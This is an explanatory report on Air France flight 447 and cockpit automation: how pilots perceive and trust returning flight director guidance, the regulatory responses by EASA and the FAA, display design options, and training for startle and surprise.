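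Even a well-timed look can mislead researchers, because a pilot may stare at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to a complicated radio instruction. People also miss things they do not expect. In a well-known experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers following part of the action in a video failed to notice somebody in a gorilla suit walking through it. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a pilot missed a change, because a pilot can notice a speed scale moving from the corner of the eye without looking at it directly.

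The equipment also introduces errors. Zon and colleagues report that in a trial before the European experiment, the analysis software sometimes calculated negative viewing times. The expert who reviewed the recordings warned that the head-mounted camera sits slightly to one side of the eye, which causes errors when a pilot looks from a near display to a distant one. The annunciator is a narrow strip next to much larger instruments, so small position errors could change whether a look is recorded as falling on it.

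Mumaw and Billman divide the path from display to response into steps. The pilot has to look at the indication, take it in, understand it, predict what the aircraft will do, and act. They consider a correct action the best single piece of evidence, because it suggests that none of these steps failed, but they would still ask whether the pilot understood the mode. They also suggest briefly hiding the display and asking for the current value of something on it, though this interrupts the task. Another option they suggest is to ask after the flight, when memory may have faded.

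An eye-tracking record from flight 447 could have shown whether the pilot flying looked at the crossbars and the annunciator, but not whether he thought following a nose-up command would return him to his cruising altitude.

### Trust after a failure

Knowing which mode the automation is in does not determine whether a person will use guidance that has failed before. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this in the early 1990s by having people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control the pumps by hand or leave them on automatic, and the researchers introduced faults. Trust fell when a fault occurred and came back gradually. In Lee and Moray's equation, present trust depends on earlier trust and on recent performance and faults.

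A simplified version shows what such a lag does. Suppose that trust after each run of the plant is

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × latest performance,

where performance is 1 for a good run and 0 for a failed one. The weights here are invented for illustration. A person who starts with full trust drops to 0.7 after one failure. Three good runs then raise trust to 0.79, 0.85 and 0.90. The person follows the system's reliability, but late. After a brief fault, trust stays too low for a while, and when a good system quietly gets worse, trust stays too high.

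Lee and Moray found that people's choice between automatic and manual control depended on their confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand, as well as their trust in the automation. Somebody who distrusts a system may therefore keep using it if manual control seems worse. The pilot flying on flight 447 had little practice in hand-flying at high altitude, which might have made any available guidance attractive, but this is conjecture because nobody recorded his confidence.

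It is uncertain how well these experiments apply to a flight director that disappears and returns within seconds. The plant's operators could see the result of a whole run before deciding what to do next. On flight 447, the pilot flying had little chance to judge the results of following the bars and could judge only whether they were there. If he took their return as a sign of good performance, his trust could have recovered without any evidence that the target was safe.

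### An experiment nobody in this group ran

The closest of these studies reproduce only part of the sequence from flight 447, in which guidance disappears and returns with a new target, and the pilot follows or rejects it.

| Study | What disappeared | What returned | Was a wrong mode or target involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Woods, Boeing 737 | Glideslope pointer and flight director bars | Nothing, as part of the test | No |
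| Mumaw and colleagues, Boeing 747 | Glideslope indications | Nothing, as part of the test | Yes, in separate events |
| Johnson and Pritchett | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, the autopilot flew the wrong mode |
| Zon and colleagues | A pilot's main flight display, for 20 seconds | The same display | No |

The European experiment comes closest to a loss and return of guidance. The researchers distracted the crew with a call about a sick passenger, and soon afterwards a display went black. The pilots had to hand over control and could later hand it back. Zon and colleagues say in one place that the failed display belonged to the pilot who was not flying, but it was presumably the flying pilot's, since otherwise the crew would not have needed a handover. Still, a black screen is much easier to notice than missing crossbars. The crew could also safely use the working display on the other side in the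 meantime, and the guidance had not changed when the failed screen came back.

The Lee and Moray experiments included failure and recovery, but the pumps' function stayed the same afterwards. Participants who resumed automatic control had to judge whether it would work, but did not have to check whether its function had changed.

A fuller test would bring the bars back with a suitable target for some pilots, an unsuitable target for others, and guidance based on wrong airspeeds for a third group. The researchers would record the bars' position and compare it with the pilots' inputs, which investigators could not fully do for flight 447. They would also need a group whose bars never came back, because otherwise nose-up inputs caused by startle or a false airspeed could be mistaken for following the bars.

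To distinguish between a harmful response in 20% of pilots and one in 40%, researchers would need about 80 pilots in each group, more than any of these studies had. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each pilot could also provide only one clean result, because anyone who has been caught out once will read the annunciator more carefully the next time.

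### Whether "loss of mode awareness" explains anything

Investigators often write that a crew lost awareness of the mode. In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to explanations of this kind. They called broad concepts such as situation awareness and complacency "folk models" because the concepts resemble everyday psychology more than science. They argued that such explanations replace one label with another. An investigator sees that a pilot missed something important, says the pilot lost awareness, and cites the missed item as proof. No observation could then show the explanation to be wrong.

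"Inadequate monitoring" has the same weakness. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) cites a 1994 NTSB statement that inadequate monitoring caused more than 80% of accidents. The review finds that researchers still have large gaps in their knowledge of what effective scanning looks like. If nobody can say what a crew should have looked at and when, a finding of inadequate monitoring is based mostly on the flight's bad outcome.

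Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust are useful scientific concepts supported by a large body of experiments. They argued that awareness differs from performance. A pilot can understand the situation correctly and still handle the aircraft badly, or misunderstand it without anything going wrong. Researchers can compare what a person believes with the actual situation before a problem occurs.

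The 747-400 experiment provides a way to compare the two positions. The eye tracker showed who looked, and the test after the flight showed who understood the modes. Without this separate evidence, saying that the 16 pilots who failed to secure the right mode lacked mode awareness would add very little. An investigator could use the test results to predict which pilots would leave VNAV ALT engaged, and the prediction could be wrong, which answers the charge that no evidence could count against the concept.

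Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still applies to the way people use the term, which covers pilots who never looked, pilots who looked without taking in the label, and pilots who read it correctly but did not know what it meant. These failures have different causes and need different remedies. A brighter annunciator might help pilots who missed the label, but it would not help those who do not know what VNAV ALT does.

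Experiments can also be circular. In the European project, Zon and colleagues describe a computer model that tested whether crews with a steep hierarchy share less awareness. The model represented a steeper hierarchy as a lower probability of passing on information, and measured shared awareness by how much and how well the crew communicated. When problems piled up, the less hierarchical crews scored higher on shared awareness. Much of that result follows from how the modellers defined their terms. The project had warned against relying on intuitive descriptions of shared awareness, because nobody could then verify a claim to have found it. Linköping University, where Dekker then worked, led that part of the project.

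The concept is most useful as a name for a measured mismatch between a person's belief and the machine's state. The cause of the mismatch needs separate evidence. On flight 447, the flight director changed from an altitude mode to vertical speed, and neither pilot announced the change. Investigators do not know which mode the pilot flying thought was active, or whether he was thinking about modes at all.

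## Displays and re-engagement rules meant to make guidance easier to judge

After flight 447, the BEA made two recommendations about the flight director to EASA, the European aviation safety agency, which approves Airbus's designs. In FRAN-2012-047, the BEA asked for a review of how the flight director's bars return, including whether a pilot should sometimes have to bring them back manually. In FRAN-2012-048, it asked for a flight director that either disappears when the stall warning sounds or gives orders that suit a stall.

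Requiring a crew action to re-engage the flight director would mainly help pilots know which target is active. The BEA expected it to make crews check the modes and whether the commands made sense, according to a passage that a contributor copied into the pilots' forum thread *AF 447 Thread No. 12*. The flight director would also then work like the autopilot and automatic thrust, which already needed a button press. Removing the bars during a stall warning addresses whether the target is suitable, because no climb target suits an aircraft that is about to stall.

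Neither change would tell a pilot whether the measurements behind the bars are correct. Regulators had already started on that problem.

### Airspeeds that agree and are wrong

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0124R3* (2017) is a binding order to correct an unsafe condition on the A330 and A340. After an airspeed failure, two airspeed sources can give similar readings while both are still wrong. The guidance computers then display the bars again and let the pilots re-engage automatic thrust and the autopilot. Once re-engaged, the autopilot may command an abrupt change in pitch.

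European and US regulators dealt with this in stages. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2017) matches the European orders with the American ones:

| European directive | US counterpart | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2010-0271 | 2011-02-09 | Add a procedure to the flight manual |
| 2011-0199 and 2013-0107 | 2013-19-14 | Install software that inhibits autopilot engagement when airspeed is unreliable |
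| 2015-0124 | 2016-25-30 | Install newer software that also handles some radio altimeter and angle-of-attack faults |

The 2010 and 2011 directives came before the BEA's final report of July 2012, so they cannot be responses to its recommendations. They deal with a related fault that the regulators already knew about.

According to a summary by the US Department of Transportation, the flight-manual procedure was meant to stop the flight directors, autopilot and automatic thrust from coming back when the airspeed readings were similar but wrong. Crews have to remember the procedure, whereas a software change works even if nobody has recognised the problem. In thirteen earlier airspeed failures reviewed by the BEA, no crew seems to have applied the unreliable airspeed procedure or switched off the flight directors.

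The software inhibits autopilot engagement when airspeed is unreliable. When two wrong speeds agree, it presumably has to use a stored record of the earlier disagreement or compare the speeds with some other measurement. Revision 1 of directive 2011-0199 belongs to this stage of the software. Directive 2015-0124 then ordered newer software, which also corrects the aircraft's behaviour when a wrong radio altimeter reading goes undetected. A fault of that kind on a Boeing led to the Turkish Airlines crash at Amsterdam. The third revision of 2015-0124 only records that Airbus had published another set of installation instructions.

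The FAA estimated that its 2017 order affected 92 aircraft on the US register and would take three hours of work on each, costing $255 per aircraft and $23,460 in total. These figures exclude parts, for which the FAA had no price, and what Airbus spent on writing the software.

The 2010 procedure covered the flight director, but the software orders describe no change to its bars. The orders apply to the flight control computers, which move the control surfaces, while separate guidance computers calculate the bars. Yet EASA lets an airline remove the 2010 procedure from an aircraft's manual once the aircraft has the 2015 software. Either that software changes the bars in ways the directive doesn't describe, or EASA considered the autopilot the main danger. The second explanation seems likelier, because the directive mentions bad commands only from the autopilot, and a pilot flying by hand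 can decide not to follow the bars.

### Removing the bars when the stall warning sounds

In its replies to the BEA about the flight director, EASA said that a review of how the bars return had led to planned changes in the computers of the A320 and the A330/A340 (*Annual Safety Recommendations Review 2014*, 2015). The flight director on these aircraft would also disconnect if there was a stall warning. EASA listed both BEA recommendations as open and was still discussing whether to change aircraft already in service.

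In its review for 2018, EASA reported that it and Airbus had examined the logic on every Airbus model. It said the stall-warning change was still to come for the A320 family, the A330/A340 and the A380. The change applies when the aircraft is flying under back-up control rules, as flight 447 was.

EASA's 2014 reply to FRAN-2012-047 does not specify whether a pilot will have to bring the flight director bars back after an ordinary airspeed failure. A contributor to *AF 447 Thread No. 12* wrote that the bars will no longer return without crew intervention, but an anonymous forum post is not enough to confirm this.

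Formal closure of the two recommendations would also not show that every aircraft had changed. According to the European site aviationreporting.eu, a recommendation is generally closed when nobody expects a further response from the organisation that received it. EASA's *Annual Safety Recommendations Review 2013* (2014) reports that since 2011 the agency had closed recommendations once it published the terms of reference for a new rule, before the rule itself was written.

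On flight 447, the bars disappeared while the flight director stayed engaged, so they could return by themselves. If "disconnected" means that the flight director switches off, a pilot would have to switch it on again. That would also meet part of FRAN-2012-047, but only after a stall warning.

On flight 447, it would have mattered whether a stall warning switched the flight director off or only hid its bars while the warning sounded. Two short stall warnings sounded while the bars were absent for the first time. If the flight director had switched off then, none of the bars' six returns would have happened unless a pilot had turned it back on. If the computers had only hidden the bars during the warning, the bars would still have been visible for about 19 seconds before the continuous warning started, including the ten seconds with a target of 6,000 feet per minute. They would then have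 been hidden for the 49 seconds in which they commanded a climb during the warning.

Either version would have removed the clearest conflict between the bars and the warning. It's less certain that either would have saved the aircraft, since the pilot flying also pulled the nose up when the bars were absent.

The change has a drawback on other flights. Turbulence probably set off the stall warning in nine of the thirteen earlier airspeed failures, and with the new logic, those crews would have lost their bars because of a gust. The loss would probably have mattered little, because they were in cruise and mainly had to keep the aircraft roughly level, but it would leave a crew that has just lost its autopilot with one less aid.

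FRAN-2012-048 would also have allowed a flight director that commands the pilot to lower the nose, which would give a confused pilot something useful to follow. But if the warning were false, following the bars would lead to an unnecessary descent. Removing the bars is more cautious because it leaves the pilot with the warning and no contradictory instruction.

The stall warning can also fail, because it stops below 60 knots, when the computers ignore the angle-of-attack sensors. The BEA asked EASA to review this, but EASA disagreed because the limit prevents false warnings and nobody knows how the aircraft flies at such extreme angles. A flight director that was only hidden during the warning could therefore come back when the warning stopped, even if the aircraft was still stalled, while one that had switched off would stay off.

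Angle-of-attack sensors can also get stuck. In November 2008, two of them stuck on an A320 in level flight near Perpignan and didn't move for the rest of the flight. The crew later tested the aircraft's protections against high angles of attack, lost control and crashed into the sea. Directive 2015-0124 includes better detection of blocked sensors, even when several are blocked at once. This makes the stall warning a more reliable basis for removing the bars.

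### Does pressing a button make pilots check?

The autopilot already required a button press to re-engage, as the BEA wanted for the flight director, so its history gives some idea of what that requirement achieves.

EASA's *2015 Annual Safety Recommendations Review* describes an Air France A340's approach to Paris in March 2012. Two nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 1,600 feet above the normal glide path when the autopilot captured a false beam from the landing system. The nose rose from 1 to 26 degrees and the speed dropped from 163 to 130 knots. The crew disconnected both autopilots and pushed the nose down.

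About 30 seconds later, the pilot flying engaged an autopilot again to fly a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away for another landing attempt. But the approach modes were still active, and the aircraft pitched down to −5 degrees and descended. He then realised that the modes on the annunciator were wrong and disengaged the autopilot eight seconds after engaging it. He selected full go-around power at about 2,000 feet, some 700 feet below where he had engaged the autopilot. The crew landed safely on their next approach.

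The pilot had to press a button to engage the autopilot, but this didn't make him check the mode first. He noticed the problem quickly, and may have connected the descent with the autopilot more easily because he had just engaged it himself. A pilot has no such reminder when a flight director bar returns.

Having the crew press a button to re-engage the autopilot is also a poor test of its inputs. Two of the thirteen earlier crews re-engaged an autopilot while two speed readings agreed but were wrong. Unless they compared the readings with pitch and thrust, the crews could detect the error no better than the computers could.

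Requiring pilots to press a button to bring the bars back might still have helped on flight 447, because neither pilot would have got round to it and the bars would have stayed off. This may be the rule's main benefit for an overloaded crew, and it does not require the pilots to check anything.

Requiring pilots to re-engage guidance manually also keeps sound guidance off until they do so. In a forum discussion about whether automatic return is useful, EMIT (2017) raised the case of a flight director that stays hidden after valid data have come back, until somebody switches it off and on again. Doing this takes only a moment, but a pilot who is fighting a roll and hearing alarms may not have time, or may not remember that the guidance is available.

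A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let

- *p* be the chance that the returning guidance is sound,
- *b* the benefit of having sound guidance at once,
- *h* the harm from following unsound guidance,
- *d* the share of the benefit lost by making the pilot ask for it,
- *c* the share of unsound guidance that the pilot rejects because of the required action.

Return on request is better than automatic return if

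(1 − *p*) × *c* × *h* > *p* × *d* × *b*.

Suppose that asking removes half the benefit and that pilots reject 30% of the unsound guidance, roughly the share of pilots in the 747-400 experiment who corrected an unsuitable mode after looking at it. If the chance that the inputs are valid is 0.83, the earlier illustrative estimate, and the target is always suitable, the harm would have to be about eight times the benefit for asking to be worthwhile. If the chance that both the inputs and the target are right is only 0.41, the harm would have to be just 1.2 times the benefit.

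If the crew is too busy to ask at all, *d* and *c* are both 1. For leaving the bars off to be better than showing them automatically, the harm from bad guidance then has to be about five times the benefit from good guidance in the optimistic case, but only 0.7 times the benefit when the target is doubtful. So when the target is doubtful, leaving the bars off could be better even if the harm is slightly less than the benefit.

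These inputs are all guesses, but they suggest one rule may not suit every phase of flight. In cruise, a crew can keep an airliner safe for a few minutes by holding a sensible pitch and thrust, so the bars help little. They help much more on an approach in cloud close to the ground, where a pilot needs precise guidance to find the runway. Return on request therefore suits an airspeed failure in cruise.

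Designers could also change the mode in which the bars return. Guidance to stay level would be safer than guidance to continue an accidental climb, and it would match what most of the thirteen crews did. On flight 447, however, it would soon have become unsuitable, because the aircraft climbed too high for its engines to keep it level. Detecting that would require a rule that takes account of speed and thrust.

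EASA was considering a rule of this kind after the A340 incident. It wanted a system that would warn the crew when an approach was too high and prevent automatic glide path capture from arming there, and it sent a proposal for the warning to an industry standards group. The recommendation was still open in 2015. The idea is promising because it would withhold a mode based on the aircraft's position, even when every computer is working properly.

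### Showing doubt about the data

Flight director bars are either visible or absent, so they cannot show that the data the computers are using may be unreliable. A confidence display would show how likely the data are to be valid, for example with a percentage or a colour beside the guidance.

Existing aircraft produce some information that such a display could use. EASA reported in 2014 that on Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls, except the A350, the flight control system can sometimes detect that an airspeed is wrong while the pilot's main display still shows it. EASA and Airbus were studying whether to mark such speeds as doubtful. On the A350, the display switches automatically to a suitable airspeed.

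If the display only marks the speed as unreliable, the pilot must still find a better reading, which is hard in an emergency. Automatic switching removes that work, but it changes the source of the information without a command from the crew. If the computer switches to a faulty source, the pilot no longer sees the correct reading. On flight 447, the monitoring pilot made a similar mistake by hand when he switched the right-hand display to the air data system that was still iced.

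A confidence display can mislead pilots if it calculates its percentage from how closely the sensors agree and its designers assumed that sensors fail independently. In the earlier calculation, returning guidance that started from even odds would be rated at 83%. If ice is blocking the probes together, the correct figure is 61%, so 39 out of 100 such ratings would accompany invalid inputs, rather than the 17 implied by the display. The display would overstate confidence most in the conditions that cause the fault, and a pilot who had learned to trust the number would be worse off than one who was simply suspicious.

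A display that often shows low confidence in good data is also harmful. Pilots learn to ignore it, and it may lead them to abandon sound guidance in bad weather.

Even a correct confidence rating could mislead a pilot about the guidance as a whole. During the longest display of the bars on flight 447, the airspeeds used to generate them were correct. An accurate confidence display would therefore have shown high confidence beside a bar commanding a climb into a stall, and the pilot flying might have trusted the bar more. The display would need to make clear that it rates the airspeed data, not the commanded climb.

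Warnings about doubtful data can also disappear when a pilot most needs them. If an aircraft gets into an unusual attitude, some main flight displays "declutter", removing less important symbols so that the pilot can concentrate on recovering. After a West Air Sweden aircraft crashed in January 2016, Swedish investigators asked EASA to ensure that decluttering does not remove relevant cautions.

EASA's *Reply to Safety Recommendation SWED-2016-005* sets out the resulting guidance to manufacturers. As long as a display still shows required flight information, decluttering should not remove the failure messages and flags for that information, or the comparison alerts that appear when two sources disagree. A display may remove a doubtful reading together with its flag, but it should not show the reading without the flag, because the reading would then look trustworthy.

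This guidance is part of an accepted method for meeting the certification rules, so it uses "should". EASA also checked the large aeroplanes it had certified and found the same weakness only in the Dassault Falcon 2000, 2000EX and 50EX with one older type of display. It judged modifying them impractical because the displays were nearing obsolescence and the software change would be expensive. Dassault was to inform the operators instead. EASA closed the recommendation with the status "agreement", although those aircraft keep their old displays.

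### Making a mode change noticeable

The annunciator already shows a mode change, but pilots often fail to look at it or to act on what they see. Designers can add a sound, a flashing light or a vibration, which pilots can notice without looking at the annunciator. These cues therefore help most with the active target.

Alerts for every mode change would soon become a nuisance, because the modes change many times on a normal flight. The European rules therefore focus on changes connected with a danger, such as speed protection, in which the guidance system abandons its current target to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly or too fast.

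EASA explains that since 2007 its certification specifications for large aeroplanes (CS-25) have required a guidance system in use to prevent large departures from the normal speed range. The system can do this by controlling or guiding the aircraft, or by alerting the crew. The accompanying advice to manufacturers recommends an alert whenever speed protection stays active, in addition to the indication of any mode reversion. For low speed, the alert should include a sound and a visual signal.

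A low-speed alert is a sensible response to what the simulator studies found. Some experienced 737 pilots did not know how their aircraft would respond to too steep a climb, so they would not have learned much from the new mode's name alone. The alert gives them the reason for the mode change and points to the problem they have to solve, even if they have forgotten what the mode does.

If the flight director on flight 447 had met this standard and was using a correct airspeed, it should have abandoned the target of 1,400 feet per minute or warned about the speed. But EASA treats flying by hand separately in its reply and mentions other protections for it, such as the force a pilot feels on the controls. So it is uncertain how much the rule would help a pilot who is following the bars by hand.

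After three accidents prompted it to study go-arounds, the BEA asked regulators to require a way of alerting crews to low speed. EASA considered its existing rules adequate for new designs. For aircraft already in service, a working group advising the FAA reviewed accidents and did not find enough evidence to justify an expensive compulsory change, though discussions continued. Improvements in certification rules can therefore take decades to reach most cockpits, because airliners stay in service so long.

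Colour also helps to separate alerts from ordinary information. A rule reproduced in EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* requires designers to limit red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts. The A330's green flight director bars fit this rule, but the rule does not address their prominent position in the centre of the display.

Another convention is the "dark cockpit", which EASA describes in a reply about the A320's fuel pumps. When every system is set as expected, no lights are on, so any light on the panel stands out. The loss of flight director guidance stands out less, because the most prominent change is that the bars disappear. The A330's red flag helps, but it disappears when the bars return, even if they have a new target. A mark that stayed on until a pilot acknowledged the new mode would keep the change visible, and the pilot could use the bars in the meantime.

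On the older Airbus A300 and A310, a stick shaker already vibrates the controls when a stall is near, and EASA considered this a sufficient addition to the stall warning. The pilot needs to make only one kind of response to it. Mode changes are harder to signal by touch because a vibration may alert the pilot to a change without identifying the new mode. The pilot still has to read the annunciator, and the behavior of the 747-400 pilots who looked at the wrong mode without correcting it suggests that problems often occur at this step.

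### Showing where the guidance leads

A display could put the active target beside the flight director bar. Pilots could then tell a target of "Climb 1,400 ft/min" from one of "35,000 ft" without looking separately at the annunciator. The unit has to be prominent so that pilots do not confuse an angle with a rate. The label would show the target, but a pilot would still have to know that an aircraft near its ceiling cannot sustain that climb.

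Predictive displays go further by showing what will happen if the aircraft continues as it is. A line showing the flight path crossing 35,000 feet and continuing upwards would make the lack of an altitude limit obvious. Adding the predicted speed would also help the pilot judge whether the guidance is suitable, because the pilot could see the aircraft slowing towards a stall.

The A330's speed trend arrow is a simple predictive display, and on flight 447 it was probably wrong at a critical moment because a blocked probe had just cleared. A longer prediction based on the same data would have made the error larger. Designers would need to remove or mark the prediction for a few seconds after an airspeed reading recovers, even though the reading is correct again.

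Showing how close the aircraft is to a stall avoids some of this dependence on airspeed. The BEA asked EASA and the FAA to evaluate an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots could read directly. In its 2013 review, EASA agreed that information based on the angle of attack can help prevent a loss of control, but it opposed displaying the raw value because crews would need special training to use another gauge, which would add a little work on normal flights for little benefit. EASA preferred to use the angle of attack to draw warning bands on the airspeed scale, which pilots already know how to read.

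EASA pointed out that these bands can remain available even when the airspeed is invalid. The crew of flight 447 had no such bands, so the preferred design would have helped only if its engineers had made the bands independent of the faulty speeds. EASA acknowledged that it based its position on "the absence of research data to the contrary".

EASA reported in 2014 that Airbus was modifying its future displays to show "STALL STALL" on the main flight display whenever the stall warning sounds. The change would apply to the A320, A330 and A340 families, the A380, the A350 and the military A400M, and EASA was still discussing whether to extend it to existing aircraft. The crew would see the warning in the same place as the bars, and if the bars were also removed, no displayed command would compete with it.

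The text still depends on the same sensors as the audible warning, so it would be wrong or absent whenever the warning was. It also can't convince a pilot who believes the warning is false, as some crews in the BEA's survey did. EASA's 2014 replies on the flight director and the stall text mention no trials with pilots, so they don't show how many pilots would lower the nose on seeing the text and how many would keep looking for another explanation.

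## Training and testing people to judge automated guidance

Even with good displays, pilots need to know how to respond. The copilots of flight 447 had trained for both a stall and a loss of airspeed readings, and the BEA explains why neither exercise prepared them for the emergency over the Atlantic.

The pilots had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions while learning to fly the Airbus A320. The simulator sessions were flown at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees knew the stall warning was coming and had their response ready. In cruise at 35,000 feet, a much smaller increase in the angle of attack sets off the warning, which a low-altitude exercise doesn't teach.

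The airspeed exercise included none of the failure messages that the crew later faced. The crew also knew the scenario in advance, so they never found out how startle would affect them or their teamwork. The BEA accepts that a simulator can't easily reproduce all the faults that make an aircraft lose its airspeed readings.

The BEA makes a broader criticism of how airlines rely on procedures. Designers assume that a crew will first steady the aircraft, then work out what is wrong, then choose the right procedure. On flight 447 the crew did not steady the aircraft, which made the other two steps impossible, so teaching them more procedures would not have helped much.

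The BEA made four recommendations to EASA about surprise:

- review training requirements so that pilots learn to keep working as a crew when something surprises them (FRAN-2012-042);
- strengthen crew training so that pilots acquire sound automatic responses for unexpected, emotionally charged situations (FRAN-2012-043);
- require simulators to reproduce abnormal situations more realistically (FRAN-2012-045);
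- put surprise into the training scenarios themselves (FRAN-2012-046).

A pilot's automatic responses are useful only if they suit many situations, as holding a moderate pitch and thrust does in cruise. Aviation authorities have required annual training to cover startle and surprise, according to TU Delft's *Unpredictable training better prepares pilots for emergencies* (2019).

### Expected and unexpected emergencies

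Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. They first presented emergencies just as the pilots had practised them, and all 18 responded correctly. They then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, and the pilots took longer to respond, often struggled and sometimes made critical errors. The press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) gives no error rates.

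Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills leave out recognition. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure practises responding to it, but not working out that an engine has failed.

The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* describes a closer comparison, in which 20 pilots each recovered from a stall once when they expected it and once when they didn't. They had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected. The unexpected stall also increased both their measured surprise and their startle, but surprise increased more.

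In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots with stronger startle responses to simulated events reacted more slowly to a secondary listening task. But the scenarios that startled pilots the most did not reliably slow them the most, probably because workload also differed between scenarios.

### Practising without knowing what comes next

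Annemarie Landman, who studied startle and surprise in a joint project of TU Delft and the Dutch institute TNO, concluded that simulator training should be more varied and less predictable. She and her colleagues tested this with 20 airline pilots flying a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot practised engine and rudder failures in 14 short runs over about 30 minutes.

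Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and practised the same failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would fail. The researchers mixed the failures for this second group and varied their timing, their severity and the wind.

All the pilots then flew from a different airport. The right engine lost much of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. At low speed, the good engine's thrust could roll the aircraft more strongly than the remaining controls could correct. To land safely, a pilot had to approach faster than usual or use less thrust on the good engine, and none of the pilots had practised either.

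Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. By the time the aircraft had slowed to 80 knots, the varied group had set the good engine to an average of 19% of full throttle, compared with 56% in the predictable group. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they began to lose control, which made the roll worse.

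If the type of practice made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 180 such experiments. The size of the benefit is less certain because each group had only ten pilots. The true success rate could be from about 56% to nearly 100% after varied practice, and from about 3% to 56% after predictable practice.

Another test in the same experiment is more relevant to automated guidance. After take-off, the displayed airspeed fell behind the real airspeed by one knot every second. Pilots could discover the fault by comparing the displayed airspeed with the aircraft's pitch, vertical speed or ground speed. The pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault, and the others took 136. One pilot with varied practice never identified it.

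The 18-second difference could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster. Both groups rated their startle at 2.9 out of 5. The varied practice clearly helped pilots apply what they had learned about uneven thrust to a new problem, but it did not noticeably help them judge whether an instrument was correct, which they had not practised. Two minutes is also a long time, given that on flight 447 the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

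Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot*, tested training for this kind of failure with 40 volunteer crews from a US airline. Every second crew received a briefing on pitch, power, bank and the time available, followed by simulator practice. Each crew then flew one of two scenarios. In the high-altitude scenario, the aircraft lost its air data and then a fire bell rang. The trained crews flew significantly better than the untrained crews, and correct diagnosis was a significant factor in the high-altitude results.

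The crews had practised with different scenarios from those in the test, but they had been taught pitch and power settings that suited it. The study also measured how well they flew rather than whether they recognised bad guidance. A pilot who holds a known pitch can do well on such a test without looking at the flight director.

### Knowing how the automation works

Pilots also need to understand what the automation will do. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots a questionnaire about five events in which a properly working system had surprised its crew. Each pilot explained three of the events, and the researchers used 178 of the questionnaires.

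| What the automation did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude during altitude capture | 49% |
| Ignored a new heading just after take-off | 48% |
| Kept its heading after the pilot entered a new runway | 29% |
| Missed altitude restrictions on a programmed descent | 21% |

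The first event is easy to explain because a pilot flying by hand can overshoot the beam for the same reasons. The next two depend on rules that have no equivalent in manual flying. For example, many autopilots won't turn after take-off until they reach a certain height. Most aircraft don't display this height or let the pilot change it. The last two depend on calculations inside the flight management computer that the pilot can't see.

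The quality of the pilots' explanations did not differ detectably with rank, flying hours, time in automated aircraft or the source of their automation training, even though the captains had flown an average of 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418. This is a stronger result than that of Sarter and Woods, who found that experienced pilots did better than trainees on some tasks.

Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations overall. They may find it predictable because they understand it, so this result doesn't mean that instructors should tell pilots the system is predictable. For the programmed descent, pilots who considered the system both more predictable and more complex gave better explanations. They probably see it as a machine with many rules rather than one that sometimes behaves erratically.

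The study measured written explanations, which pilots could compose without flying an aircraft. A pilot who explains a mode well on paper may still forget about it in the cockpit, as some of Sarter and Woods's pilots did with the autothrottle.

Mauro and colleagues propose that pilots should learn four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches that target or fails to. The last would have been the most useful on flight 447, because the returning flight director kept commanding a climb above the old cruising altitude. But a pilot who knew how each mode behaves would still have had to find out that vertical speed was the active one. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* makes the same distinction between a good mental model and current information about the system. Pilots can learn the model in a classroom,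 but they have to monitor the system in flight to know its current state.

### Calling out modes and watching the flight path

A mode call-out is a simple way for pilots to share mode information. When the annunciator changes, one pilot reads the new mode aloud and the other checks it. This forces at least one of them to look and gives the other a chance to object.

Call-outs have three weaknesses. Pilots can stop making them when they are busy, or read out a label without thinking about what it means. On the Turkish Airlines flight, a call of "retard" would have sounded just as the crew expected. A spoken report can also be wrong, as when the second officer of the Royal Majesty told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not.

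A more useful call-out would include the target and compare it with the aircraft's situation. "Vertical speed, plus 1,400, we're above our altitude" takes slightly longer to say than "vertical speed", but it makes the conflict obvious. Nobody appears to have tested this wording, and a crew could not say that much at every routine change. It would be most useful after guidance has disappeared and returned.

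Crews can also compare the aircraft's path with the path they intended, which doesn't require them to know the mode. A draft model circular from ICAO (2018), the UN's aviation agency, on preventing loss of control calls for early recognition of any divergence from the intended flight path and for training in "progressive intervention strategies for the pilot monitoring". Presumably, the monitoring pilot starts with a call-out, gives a specific instruction if the other pilot doesn't respond, and finally takes the controls.

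The BEA considers that the monitoring pilot's calls for a descent on flight 447 were imprecise, but would have been sufficient to manage the situation in the short term if his colleague had fully acted on them. So better monitoring alone might not have been enough, and he also needed a way to make sure the aircraft descended.

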